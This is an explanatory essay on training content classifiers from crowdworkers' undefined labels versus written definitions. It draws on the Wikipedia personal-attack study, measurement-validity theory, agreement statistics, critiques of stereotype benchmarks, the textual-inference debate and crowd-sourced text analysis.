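# Crowdworker labels in place of definitions: what goes wrong when classifiers are trained on annotators' intuitions

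## How human labels train a classifier, and where a definition fits

A classifier is a program that sorts items into categories, such as spam and not spam. Developers usually build one by supervised learning, which means collecting examples, asking people to label them, and fitting a statistical model that predicts labels for new examples. People use some category names, such as "toxic", "hateful" and "harmful", in different senses and argue over them. Defining such a word is slow work, so many developers instead ask crowdworkers to label the examples by their own understanding of it. Crowdworkers are paid per task through an online platform and usually have no specialist training. Their labels are called implicit because they are based on a vague definition or none at all. Once the classifier is in use, its scores determine in practice what counts as toxic, even though nobody has written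 down what the word covers.

### From comments to scores

Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon documented the whole procedure in *Ex Machina* (2016), where they set out to find personal attacks among 63 million comments on Wikipedia's talk pages, which editors use to discuss articles and each other's edits. They worked at the Wikimedia Foundation and Jigsaw, a Google unit. "Personal attack" is narrower than "toxic", but the steps for building a toxicity classifier are the same.

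They first had to choose which comments to label. Only 0.9 percent of a random sample of 37,611 comments were attacks, and training a model takes many examples of both attacks and other comments. So they added 78,126 comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks, written around the time of a block, and 16.9 percent of these were attacks. Other teams most often search by keyword. Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025), in *Web(er) of Hate*, surveyed 135 hate speech datasets and found that 73 of them were built with keyword or hashtag searches. Choosing keywords is already a kind of decision about meaning, because a team that searches for slurs will collect little of the abuse that doesn't contain them.

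Annotators then had to say whether the comment contained a personal attack or harassment. The form had boxes for an attack on the recipient ("you suck"), an attack on a third party ("Bob sucks"), an attack that the comment only quoted, and any other kind. It did not define "attack" or quote any of Wikipedia's written policy on personal attacks, which had partly prompted the study. The team had tried several wordings of the question on 1,000 comments and kept the one that produced the most agreement.

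Crowdworkers on the platform Crowdflower gave the answers. Each had to score at least 70 percent on ten test questions, and more test questions appeared throughout the job. The researchers wrote these questions, so their own idea of an attack had some influence on who could label. The filter was weak, removing roughly the worst 2 percent of contributors.

Wulczyn and his co-authors had at least ten people label each comment, then combined their answers into one label, a step called aggregation. The standard method is a majority vote, which treats a comment that six of ten people called an attack the same as one that all ten did. The team also tried using the proportion as the label, so seven votes out of ten became 0.7. Models trained on proportions did better, even at predicting the majority's answer.

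The team used three fifths of the labelled comments for training, one fifth for tuning and one fifth for testing. The model received only the text, broken into words or short runs of characters, and the training procedure adjusted its weights until its outputs came close to the annotators' labels. It could then give any new comment a score between 0 and 1. To turn scores into decisions, the researchers set a threshold of 0.425, where the number of false alarms equalled the number of misses, so the classifier flagged the same share of comments as people had. At that setting it caught 63 percent of the attacks, and 63 percent of the comments it flagged were attacks.

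The researchers evaluated the model mainly by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless comment. Plain accuracy would mislead, because a program that never flagged anything would be correct on about 99 percent of a random sample. On comments held back from training, the model's AUC was 97.2 percent, compared with 95.5 percent for the pooled answers of three crowdworkers on the same test.

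In all these figures, "attack" means a comment that most of the crowdworkers marked as one. The test labels came from the same form and the same pool of workers as the training labels. Geiger, Cope and colleagues (2021), in *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited*, point out that developers typically evaluate a model only on a held-back part of the original dataset, which makes systematic flaws in that dataset hard to spot. Wulczyn and colleagues acknowledged that they knew little about their 4,053 annotators, who might understand "personal attack" differently from the Wikipedia community. They also asked who defines the truth for the property in question.

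### Four levels, one of them missing

Political scientists had already faced that question with words like "democracy". Adcock and Collier (2001), in *Measurement Validity*, proposed a scheme of four levels, from a loose idea down to a number. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapted it for evaluating AI systems and renamed indicators "measurement instruments" and scores "measurements".

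| Level | What it is | In a toxicity project |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | The whole range of meanings people attach to a word | Insults, threats, slurs, contempt, for some people any swearing |
| Systematized concept | One explicit definition from that range, with a link to things one can observe | A written account of which remarks count, against whom, and which do not |
| Measurement instrument | The procedure that produces labels or scores | Guidelines, annotators, voting rule, classifier, threshold |
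| Measurements | The results | "Toxic", or 0.83, for a given comment |

Systematization turns the background concept into the systematized concept, and operationalization turns that into a working procedure. Wallach and colleagues walk through both for text that demeans social groups. They first choose the groups, such as women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. They then take a definition from earlier research, about text that dehumanizes, offends or threatens people's sense of security or dignity, and find it still too broad to measure. So they name linguistic patterns that a reader could point to in the text, such as likening a group to an animal or to a disease. The count of each pattern is a variable, and the sum of the counts gives the extent of demeaning text. The decision about whether sociolinguists, members of the groups or crowdworkers should do the counting comes only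 after these steps.

A project that relies on implicit labels skips the second level, the systematized concept, and each annotator goes straight from the background concept to a label. In *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems*, Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues (2026) describe how crowdworkers label examples by their own implicit understandings, and a classifier trained on those labels is left to "stand in for a systematized concept". They call this shortcut tempting because defining a concept is hard. People may grasp it only by intuition and be unable to put it into words, and nobody may be able to list all the cases it should cover. A loose definition leaves the scope unsettled, while a tight one wrongly excludes some cases and includes others. The recommended remedy, working through the literature and consulting experts and affected communities, takes a lot of money and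 time.

Without a written definition, people still decide what a label means when they pick the comments, word the question, recruit the annotators and set the threshold. But these decisions never appear together in a form that an outsider could read.

### How much annotators are told

"No definition" can describe several different situations, and the arguments in this field often run them together.

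In the simplest case, annotators read a comment and mark whether it is toxic, without a definition of the word. The Wikipedia form was close to this, because its examples showed whom an attack might target but not what makes a remark an attack.

Some projects give annotators a definition of a sentence or two. The makers of Perspective API, a widely used toxicity scorer, told annotators that a "very toxic" comment was a very hateful, aggressive or disrespectful one, likely to make them leave a discussion. This narrows the concept somewhat, though people can disagree about "disrespectful" nearly as easily as about "toxic". Adcock and Collier warned scholars against stopping at a one-sentence definition. In their view, a systematized concept also needs an account of the concept's parts and of how it differs from neighbouring concepts.

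Content analysts call detailed labeling guidelines a codebook. *Better Crowdcoding* (Budak, Garrett and Sude, 2021) used a 572-word codebook for incivility in online political comments. It defined incivility, listed the attributes that make a message uncivil, with examples of each, and described common errors, such as counting features that look uncivil but fall outside the definition. Wallach and colleagues would ask for at least that much, with counterexamples and notes on context, followed by training and a pilot study to reveal ambiguities. In traditional content analysis, as Geiger and colleagues summarize it, training can also lead to revisions of the codebook, because trainees run into cases that its writers had not foreseen.

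Budak and colleagues report that codebooks are relatively uncommon in crowd labelling. Workers more often receive a sentence or two for each label, and training exercises are rarer still. Most projects, they write, offer little guidance beyond the labels themselves. They give no percentages, so this is an informed judgement rather than a count. For the rarity of codebooks they cite *Content Analysis by the Crowd* (2017), which also found that minor changes to the instructions made no significant difference to data quality. That result may well encourage teams to keep instructions short, but rewording an instruction is a much smaller change than adding a full codebook.

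Of the 135 hate speech datasets that Wang and colleagues examined, 23 (17 percent) reported no definition, 71 (53 percent) adopted an earlier one and 41 (30 percent) stated their own. These figures cover definitions found in the papers and don't show whether annotators saw them. A team can quote a definition in its introduction and still give its annotators only a label. Papers often omit much simpler details too. Geiger and colleagues cite an earlier study of machine-learning papers on Twitter data, in which only 55 percent of those with a new human-labelled dataset specified how many people had labelled it.

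Cost explains much of this. According to *Revolt* (2017), a paper on labelling without guidelines, the cost of writing comprehensive guidelines is often prohibitive, even for concepts that seem simple. The paper also describes how incomplete guidelines lead workers to interpret the concept differently and label inconsistently.

### Agreement, and what it leaves open

Researchers judge labels by their reliability and validity. A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it captures the concept its makers say it captures.

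Labels can be perfectly reliable and still invalid. Geiger and colleagues describe a paper that claimed to tell criminals from other people by their faces with very high accuracy. The pictures of criminals were prison mugshots, and the rest came from a professional networking site. The labels would have come out the same on every repetition, but critics argued that the classifier trained on them was a smile detector.

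Validity also depends on first choosing what a concept means. Adcock and Collier imagine someone asking whether Mexico before 2000 deserved 5 out of 10 on a scale of democracy. They say the question has no clear answer until the person specifies which concept of democracy they mean. Similarly, whether a comment deserves a toxicity score of 0.83 has no clear answer until someone specifies which concept of toxicity they mean. Reliability is easier to check because it takes only a second set of labels, and the usual evidence for it is agreement between annotators.

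Raw agreement flatters, because two people who label at random will agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for that. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, give the formula as

κ = (Aₒ − Aₑ) / (1 − Aₑ)

where Aₒ is the observed agreement and Aₑ is the agreement to expect by chance, given how often each annotator uses each label. Suppose two annotators label 100 posts. Both flag the same 10, each flags 10 more that the other lets pass, and neither flags the remaining 70.

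- Observed agreement: (10 + 70) / 100 = 0.80.
- Chance agreement: each annotator flags 20 percent of the posts, so by chance both would flag 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 of them and both would pass 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, which makes 0.68.
- Kappa: (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.12 / 0.32 = 0.375.

So annotators who agreed on 80 percent of the posts achieved only three eighths of the agreement attainable beyond chance. Of the 30 posts that at least one annotator flagged, both flagged only 10. Correcting for chance lowers the score most when a category is rare. If two people each flagged 1 percent of Wikipedia comments at random, they would agree on 98 percent of them and have a kappa of about zero.

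Kappa in this form handles only two annotators. Fleiss' kappa handles any number by calculating, for each item, the share of annotator pairs who agree. If two of three people flag a post, one of the three pairs agrees. Fleiss' kappa estimates chance agreement from everyone's pooled labels. Krippendorff's alpha divides the observed disagreement by the disagreement expected by chance and subtracts the result from 1. It can handle missing labels, which suits crowd work, where no one labels everything. It can also count some disagreements as worse than others, so that "very toxic" against "healthy" weighs more than "very toxic" against "toxic".

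The Wikipedia labels had an alpha of 0.45, meaning that annotators disagreed 55 percent as much as they would by chance. Wulczyn and colleagues said this was in line with other crowdsourced studies of toxic behaviour. It is well below 0.67, a common threshold for acceptable agreement, although Artstein and Poesio note that researchers disagree about where to set it. Budak and colleagues trained four students on their codebook, and the students reached 0.77. But they were labelling a different concept in different comments, so the higher agreement can't be attributed to the codebook alone.

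High agreement would not have shown that the labels were correct either. Artstein and Poesio note that two observers of the same event may share a prejudice and both be wrong. The Wikipedia team chose its question for the agreement it produced, which selects for reliability, but the wording that people answer most consistently may not be the one that best captures a personal attack.

A low alpha also doesn't show why annotators disagreed. They may have been careless, the question may have been vague, or the word may mean different things to different people. Researchers disagree about what to do next. Some think developers should define the concept before anyone labels anything. Others would trust annotators' intuitions because they think people can recognize toxicity better than they can define it. A third group would record the disagreement and keep it in the data instead of erasing it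 with a majority vote.

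## The case for defining the concept before labelling

People who argue for defining a concept before labelling draw on measurement theory, which social scientists use to measure things they cannot observe directly, such as intelligence or political ideology. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) proposed using it to study algorithms that treat people unfairly. In their view, many of these harms arise because the developers' procedure measures something other than what they claim. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) builds on their work and lists toxic language among the things that people can measure only indirectly.

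Applied to labelling, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A word such as "toxic" or "hateful" has several reasonable meanings.
2. Anyone who labels examples has to settle on some of those meanings, because they give different answers for some of the examples.
3. If nobody states the choice, nobody can check whether the labels follow it, and nobody can object to it.
4. So the claim that a classifier trained on the labels measures toxicity lacks support, even if the classifier predicts the labels very well.

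*Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2024), a short forerunner of *Position*, contrasts two accounts of hate speech. YouTube's policy defines it as speech that promotes violence, while a philosophy article defines it as speech that denies the basic standing of vulnerable groups. A polite post arguing that some minority should lose the vote promotes no violence but does deny the group's standing. Whichever label an annotator gives the post will match one account and contradict the other.

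Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, tested how the choice of definition affects a language model's labels. They had the model label the same texts under two different definitions. As a control, they reworded one definition without changing its requirements and measured how much the labels changed. They concluded that the labels depend on the definition supplied, and that people should read any set of labels together with the definition used to produce it.

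Adcock and Collier's point about democracy scores also applies to hate speech. A classifier might detect calls for violence well but denials of standing poorly, so there is no single answer to whether it detects hate speech.

The premise about checking is the easiest to attack, because a patient outsider with access to the labelled data can work out roughly what the annotators took the word to mean. Wallach and colleagues allow for this, writing that without an explicit definition many of the choices are accessible only indirectly, through the procedure, which people outside machine learning may find hard to engage with. That weaker premise is enough for the conclusion as long as nobody has worked out the annotators' meaning from the data.

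Jacobs and Wallach ask only that developers state which meaning of a disputed word they are using. Some traditions require scholars to agree on one meaning before they measure anything, which Jacobs and Wallach consider impractical for such words. The argument shows only that a claim is unsupported, and an unsupported claim may still be true. A benchmark (a standard test for comparing AI systems) that nobody has validated may still measure its concept well, so *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) goes too far in calling many of them largely useless because they lack validity or evidence for it.

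### Disputes about the concept and disputes about the procedure

A written definition lets people separate conceptual disputes, about whether the definition is the right one, from operational disputes, in which they accept the definition but disagree about whether the guidelines, annotators and classifier follow it.

Jacobs and Wallach give an example of people confusing the two. US courts use software called COMPAS to score how likely a defendant is to reoffend. An investigation found that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white ones. Its maker, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk score meant the same probability of reoffending for both groups. Other researchers then proved that such a tool cannot meet both standards when the groups reoffend at different rates. Jacobs and Wallach read the dispute as a disagreement about what fairness is. In their view, conducting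 it in mathematical terms hid the choice between definitions from the people it affected most.

Without a written definition, a team can't tell whether annotators disagree about how to apply a concept or about what it should cover. Suppose two annotators disagree over whether "disabled people are an inspiration to us all" demeans anyone. If a written definition covers patronizing praise, the annotator who let the remark pass may have made a mistake, which training could fix. Or that annotator may think the definition shouldn't cover praise, in which case training won't help and the team needs to discuss the definition. If the annotators have only the word "demeaning" to go on, a majority vote settles either kind of dispute without anyone having argued the point.

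Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues (2024), in *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement*, object to asking crowdworkers to mark a system's outputs as stereotyping or not before anyone has defined stereotyping. They add that developers also need to specify what amount of the concept they are measuring, in which items, and from which population. In Wulczyn and colleagues' Wikipedia data, for instance, attacks were far more common among comments by blocked users than in a random sample. A figure for how common attacks are therefore means little until someone states which comments it covers, even if "attack" is perfectly defined.

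Separating the disputes also lets more people take part. Wallach and colleagues want users, policymakers and members of marginalized groups to help choose the definition, which they can do without understanding the code that applies it. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) explored ways for community members to help write the definition, and found little earlier work on how to do this.

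### Text that demeans social groups

Wallach and colleagues' example, text that demeans social groups, shows what writing a definition involves. A team writing the definition must first choose which groups to cover, which gives other groups lower priority and, as the authors acknowledge, may reinforce existing inequities. The team must then replace a general definition with linguistic patterns that a reader can point to.

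*Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) defines demeaning text as text that disempowers a social group by casting it as different from other groups. Stereotyping also casts a group as different, but it presents some trait as a mark of genuine membership in the group. The paper lists 20 patterns of demeaning text, sorted into four families by whether the text stigmatizes a group, sets it apart as alien, reduces it to a few features, or dehumanizes it.

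Wallach and colleagues call the count of each pattern an indicator and add the indicators up. With this list, the score for a piece of text x is

D(x) = n₁(x) + n₂(x) + … + n₂₀(x)

where nₖ(x) is the number of times pattern k occurs in x. Take an invented output of three sentences:

| Sentence | Pattern | Count |
|---|---|---|
| "People over 40 are such babies." | Equates the group with children | 1 |
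| "Why are they always whining?" | Gives the group childlike traits | 1 |
| "Avoid them at all costs!" | Calls for avoiding the group | 1 |

The other 17 counts are zero, so D = 3. To score a whole set of outputs, the team adds up their D values.

A critic can attack any of these steps, because all of them are in writing. A critic might want slurs to count for more than patronizing compliments, which simple addition weights equally. Critics can also challenge the choice of patterns, as when Wallach and colleagues imagine disabled reviewers pointing out that the team forgot remarks calling disabled people "inspirational". Corvi and colleagues count such praise as demeaning, with "so brave in the face of so much adversity" as an example. A crowdworker with no definition might well let such praise pass, and the team would never learn that the question had come up.

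The patterns still leave annotators some judgement, such as whether a remark accuses a group of "deviance", and Corvi and colleagues expect that some groups will need patterns that aren't on the list. Their approach also helps by separating what a text does from its effects on people. They argue that measuring a harm such as people withdrawing from public debate requires studying how people behave, not just text. Perspective API's definition of a "very toxic" comment mixes the two, covering both hateful language and the likelihood that a reader will leave the discussion.

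### Seven kinds of evidence for validity

Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven kinds of evidence that a measurement is valid. They treat validity as a matter of degree, so no single test can establish it. Wallach and colleagues apply each kind to the definition as well as the procedure. The right-hand column of the table shows what a team can still check if it has only implicit labels.

| Kind | Question | What a team can check without a definition |
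|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the definition, procedure and scores look reasonable? | Whether scores look plausible to people, each using their own sense of the word |
| Content | Does the definition cover the important parts of the concept, and does the procedure match the definition? | Only glaring gaps, such as training data with no slurs in it |
| Convergent | Do the scores resemble those from validated measures of the same or a similar concept? | The correlation, though a low one may just mean that the concepts differ |
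| Discriminant | Do the scores differ enough from measures of other concepts? | Whether scores merely track swearing or bad mood, but not how much overlap is right |
| Predictive | Do the scores predict related things outside the measure? | Nearly all of it, which can establish that the scores are useful but not what they mean |
| Hypothesis | Do the scores bear out what people already know about the concept? | Whether they do, but not whether the concept or the procedure is to blame if they don't |
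| Consequential | What happens when people use the scores? | Whose comments disappear and who complains, but not which removals were mistakes |

A team without a definition can still run most of the tests, but it has much more trouble interpreting a bad result. Jacobs and Wallach discuss software that US health providers use to choose patients for extra care. The developers wanted the patients with the greatest needs and used predicted costs as a stand-in for need. In one such model, only 18 percent of the selected patients were Black. Black and white patients with similar predicted costs also differed in health, because unequal access to care had affected their past costs. Researchers could identify the fault because the developers had said they were looking for need. If the developers had asked only for "suitable" patients, researchers might have suspected a problem from the same figures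 but could not have told what it was.

Good results can also mislead. Jacobs and Wallach expect COMPAS scores to agree with those of other tools that use arrests as a stand-in for crimes. That agreement would not show that the scores are accurate, because all the tools would miss crimes that led to no arrest. Two toxicity classifiers could likewise agree because their developers had asked similar crowdworkers similar questions.

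Wallach and colleagues argue that a labelled test set, which some developers say they already use to check validity, covers only one very narrow kind of validity. The Wikipedia attack classifier, for example, could have scored just as well on its test set if the crowdworkers had shared a mistaken idea of an attack. This argument is convincing when the test labels come from the same form and the same pool of people as the training labels. It is weaker when trained coders have separately labelled the test set using a written definition, because comparing the classifier with their labels would provide convergent evidence.

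### StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs

StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs are benchmarks that test whether language models favour stereotypes. Both consist mainly of contrasting sentences based on crowdworkers' contributions. For *CrowS-Pairs*, Nangia, Vania and colleagues (2020) asked workers to write a sentence that expressed or violated a stereotype about a disadvantaged group, then copy it with an advantaged group substituted. A model's score is the percentage of pairs in which it assigns a higher probability to the more stereotyping sentence, and the ideal is 50 percent. The three models the team tested scored between 60.5 and 67.0.

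Both benchmarks came with a general definition of a stereotype. According to Wallach and colleagues, these definitions left crowdworkers to rely on their own understandings, which may conflict on, for example, whether a true generalization about a group can be a stereotype.

Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021) examined the results in *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*. They read test items to draw up a list of faults, and four of them then labelled random samples of 100 items. They also examined WinoBias and Winogender, which test for gender stereotypes about occupations using sentences written by the tests' creators. For Winogender, they labelled all 120 items. The last column of the table excludes basic errors, such as misspellings or changing several things at once.

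| Benchmark | Items | No fault found | No fault beyond basic errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet, single sentences | 2,106 | 6% | 10% |
| StereoSet, sentence and continuation | 2,123 | 0% | 9% |
| CrowS-Pairs | 1,508 | 3% | 7% |
| WinoBias, solvable from syntax | 792 | 38% | 48% |
| WinoBias, needing world knowledge | 792 | 22% | 28% |
| Winogender | 120 | 58% | 59% |

The title comes from a StereoSet item about race in which someone says they like Norwegian salmon (the original misspells "Norwegian") and the next sentence is about an exchange student. One CrowS-Pairs item compares a bet on a Scottish horse with a bet on an American one. Another StereoSet item follows a sentence about Afghanistan with "Most people there are Muslim", which is true.

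An in-house editor then counted each type of fault in the same samples. In about 100 CrowS-Pairs items, he found 33 where neither sentence was clearly more stereotyping than the other, 30 with unnatural wording and 12 whose supposed stereotype was irrelevant, harmless or not really a stereotype. In StereoSet's single sentences, 39 items compared unrelated groups or attributes. Blodgett and colleagues think these counts are probably too low, since he could count only the faults he noticed.

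Nangia and colleagues had already checked the quality of CrowS-Pairs by having five more workers judge each pair, and had dropped 490 of the original 2,000. On average, annotators agreed 80.9 percent of the time on whether a pair was valid. But each used their own idea of a stereotype to judge whether a stereotype or its opposite was present and which sentence was more stereotypical. So agreement could be high even if the pairs, taken together, didn't test any one concept.

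The figures don't show how much of the trouble a definition would have prevented. Blodgett and colleagues applied a strict standard, ruling an item out for a single fault. Nobody has had the same crowdworkers write new pairs from a detailed definition. WinoBias and Winogender did better, but they had expert writers as well as a narrower concept, and many of their items were faulty too. Wallach co-wrote both the critique and the position paper that cites it. Nangia and colleagues had crowdworkers write sentences for testing language models and collected no training data, so the evidence concerns the missing definition and not what a classifier learns.

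### Whether the work is worth it

Both benchmarks stayed in use. *Addressing Stereotypes in Large Language Models* (2025) uses them to detect bias, but cautions that a model which shows no bias on them may still be biased. Wallach and colleagues have met people who defend this kind of practice by saying that current evaluations are flawed but "kind of work". The researchers reply that this is not good enough now that companies use the systems so widely, and that a shared process would make it easier to see which results are comparable.

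The reply would be stronger with evidence that a badly defined benchmark had led someone to a wrong decision. Blodgett and colleagues examined the sentences but didn't test whether removing the faulty ones would change how models rank. Still, we can't say a classifier "works" without a standard for what counts as working. A forum owner who only wants fewer complaints can count complaints, and may not need a definition. But a company that tells the public its product detects hate speech is making a claim about a concept, and a drop in complaints wouldn't show that the claim is true.

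Missing definitions are less common than the argument might suggest, at least in research on language models. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks, and 78.2 percent of these defined what they measured. But the reviewers judged 47.8 percent of the definitions to be contested, including that of "harmlessness", and only 53.4 percent of the benchmarks came with any evidence of validity. Many developers therefore define a concept without checking that their test measures it.

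The most practical objection to Wallach and colleagues' approach is that getting the field to adopt it would be a lot of work. They largely concede the point, answering "Correct" and adding that any other way of improving evaluation would be a lot of work too. They think a developer who has already thought through the assumptions will find writing them down fairly easy, and that nobody has to hire a social scientist to do it. They also want stronger evidence when the stakes are higher, so a small project could reasonably do less. As a precedent, they cite IBM's System/360 computers of the 1960s, whose designers separated the machine's logical structure from its physical construction. The comparison suggests that separating a specification from its implementation can be worthwhile, though engineers can usually specify a computer far more exactly than anyone can define a concept such as "insult".

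Agarwal and colleagues tried to reduce the work of defining concepts by having a language model draft the definitions. Two experts, both co-authors, then spent about 15 hours each comparing the drafts for a single concept with a version based on earlier research. Checking a definition can take a lot of expert time even when a model writes it. Easier drafting also does little for a team that has the time and money but can't say what it wants the definition to capture.

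## The case for letting annotators judge by intuition

People can often apply a word consistently without being able to define it. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein gave the example of "game". Board games, ball games and patience have no single feature in common, yet speakers use the word without trouble. He argued that someone can know what a game is without being able to define it. People who would let annotators judge by intuition think "toxic" works in much the same way. In their view, a developer who asks for labels is collecting knowledge that people have but can't turn into rules.

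They also think an early definition can make annotators miss cases. Suppose a team defines an insult as a remark that applies a derogatory term to someone. "Another triumph from our resident genius" contains no such term, so annotators who follow the definition won't label it an insult, even when the sarcasm is obvious. The team can add sarcasm to the definition, but only after someone thinks of it. Annotators with no definition could have flagged the remark from the start.

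Wittgenstein allowed that people could draw a boundary around "game" for a special purpose. A company deciding which comments to delete has such a purpose, which helps the case for defining the labels.

### The dispute over textual inference

Language researchers had this argument in 2005 and 2006 about a much less contentious concept, textual inference, which is the task of deciding whether one piece of text follows from another. PASCAL, a European research network, ran a competition that tested programs on pairs of texts labelled true or false. Sammons's *Tools to Support Textual Inference* repeats the working definition, that a text entails a hypothesis if a reader can infer the hypothesis from it, as people would typically interpret the two. The definition therefore relied on ordinary judgement.

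Zaenen, Karttunen and Crouch (2005), in *Local Textual Inference*, welcomed the competition but wanted it to state more precisely which inferences count. They distinguished three kinds:

| Kind | Text | What the reader infers | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | "Bill murdered John." | Bill killed John. | The meaning of the words guarantees it |
| Conventional implicature | "Kerry didn't realize that Bush was right." | Bush was right. | "Realize" commits the writer to it, even in a negative sentence |
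| Conversational implicature | "Some soldiers were killed." | Not all of them were. | Readers assume that writers say as much as they know, but the writer can add "in fact, all of them" |

They would also have let programs use common knowledge, such as the fact that Baghdad is in Iraq, provided that someone specified how much they could use. The competition's development examples were inconsistent about this. One pair required knowing that BSE stands for bovine spongiform encephalopathy, although the abbreviation has many other meanings. Another was labeled as though programs could not use the fact that "Teen Spirit" is short for the Nirvana song "Smells Like Teen Spirit".

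Zaenen and colleagues called some of the labels plain errors. The organizers had marked "Green card is now difficult to receive" as following from "Green cards are becoming more difficult to obtain", but something that is becoming more difficult can still be easy. Most readers will accept that correction without a definition of inference. Here the critics were also relying on intuition, but they used it more carefully than the original labellers.

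They also considered the reply that such distinctions would come out "in the statistical wash" given enough data. They doubted this would happen soon, and proposed adding invented sentence pairs for each kind of inference. Language models have since learned many such distinctions from large amounts of text. But more data can't settle whether "not all of them were" should count as following from "some soldiers were killed", because that depends on how the task is defined.

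Christopher Manning, a computer scientist at Stanford, replied in 2006 with a paper whose title described local textual inference as hard to circumscribe, "but you know it when you see it". The phrase echoes Justice Potter Stewart of the US Supreme Court, who in 1964 declined to define hard-core pornography but wrote that he knew it when he saw it. Manning opposed deciding in advance which inferences to allow. He wanted annotation tasks that felt natural to untrained people, and programs that modelled the inferences people make in practice. For example, if a customer complains that a music player regularly skips during playback, the manufacturer will want to conclude that the customer has set it up and can hear music, whatever kinds of inference that takes. In a talk the same year, *Robust Textual Inference* (Manning 2006), he described the test as drawing conclusions from a text as a human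 would, with any common sense that this requires.

Zaenen and colleagues wanted to use the data to separate a program's knowledge of language from its knowledge of the world, while Manning wanted a useful program. Deniz Yuret's proposal *Targeted Textual Entailments* (2007) combined these aims. Each question would test one ability, such as telling apart the senses of a word, but ordinary readers could answer it. They can see, for example, that "They had a board meeting today" implies a committee meeting and not a plank meeting. Yuret reasoned that we know what an ability lets people do even if we don't have the best theory of it.

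Later datasets mostly followed Manning's approach. For *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015), crowdworkers wrote sentences to go with a given text, and other annotators then checked a sample of the pairs. All five people, including the writer, chose the same label for 58.3 percent of the 56,951 checked pairs, and only 2.0 percent of pairs failed to get three matching labels. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020) gave workers short instructions with a few examples. Workers had to say whether a statement was definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither, given a context, and to choose the best category if they were uncertain.

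So people with no theory of inference can agree fairly well, as Manning expected. But "definitely correct" leaves each worker to decide how strict to be about the soldiers, and not all disagreements come from carelessness. *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, 2019) reports that disagreements often persisted when more people gave ratings or when raters saw a different amount of context.

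### Goals that people can recognize but not specify

Machine-learning researchers have used the same reasoning to decide what a program should aim for. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and learns to choose the ones that earn a high numerical reward. Somebody has to write the formula for the reward, which is hard for a task like scrambling an egg. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, instead had people watch pairs of clips of the program at work, each a second or two long, and pick the better one. A second model learned to predict these choices, and its predictions served as the reward.

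If R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards that the model assigns to the two clips, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is

P(first preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

If two clips have equal total rewards, the predicted chance that a person prefers either one is 50 percent. If one clip leads by a point, its chance is 73 percent. Training adjusts the rewards until these percentages fit the choices people made, so nobody has to say what makes a clip better.

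Researchers taught a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip using about 900 human comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time. They also spent two hours writing a reward formula for the same trick, but the robot trained on it flipped less elegantly. This is about as direct a comparison of intuition and specification as the literature offers. The task was easy to judge in one respect, because anyone who can picture a backflip can see whether the robot has done one. For most of the other tasks, the researchers gave their contractors a description of a sentence or two. Companies later applied the method to chatbots by having people judge which answers were more helpful or less harmful, and people can disagree far more about what is helpful or harmful than about what counts as a backflip.

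### Can a crowd match experts?

Supporters of crowd labelling also point out that many cheap judgements can be as good as a few expensive ones. In 1907 the statistician Francis Galton reported that when visitors to a fair guessed the weight of an ox, the average of their guesses was very close to the true weight. Averaging cancels out individual errors as long as they don't tend in the same direction.

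Benoit, Conway and colleagues (2016) tested the idea on political texts in *Crowd-sourced Text Analysis*. They had two groups read 18,263 sentences from 18 British party manifestos. One group was made up of political scientists and graduate students, and the other of 1,488 crowdworkers from 49 countries. Readers marked each sentence as about economic policy, social policy or neither, then placed it on a five-point scale from left to right or from liberal to conservative. The researchers averaged the answers to get a position for each manifesto.

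The researchers compared these positions with separate surveys of experts on British politics. In the study's supplement, *Crowd-sourced Text Analysis* (2015), the correlation on economic policy is 0.91 for both the expert readers and the crowd. On social policy it is 0.82 for the expert readers and 0.74 for the crowd. In a test on immigration policy, the crowd took five hours and $360 to produce scores that correlated at 0.96 with an expert survey. A second crowd repeated the job two months later and got nearly identical results.

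These workers relied on more than intuition. Benoit and colleagues gave the crowd and the experts the same instructions, which defined both policy scales and included labelled examples. For another task, on a European Parliament debate about coal subsidies, the instructions explained the proposal and listed the arguments that counted for and against it. To take part in the manifesto task, a worker had to match the experts' unanimous labels on at least eight of ten test sentences. More test sentences appeared during the work, and anyone whose score fell below 80 percent had to leave, so a worker with an unusual idea of "left-wing" would have had trouble staying in.

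The scores also describe whole manifestos of about a thousand sentences each. Even the experts often disagreed about single sentences. In the manifestos that six of them read, all six agreed on a sentence's policy area only about 35 percent of the time. With five crowd judgements per sentence, a manifesto's score is based on about 5,000 judgements. A toxicity label usually applies to a single comment, and Benoit and colleagues warn that shorter texts would probably need more judgements per sentence.

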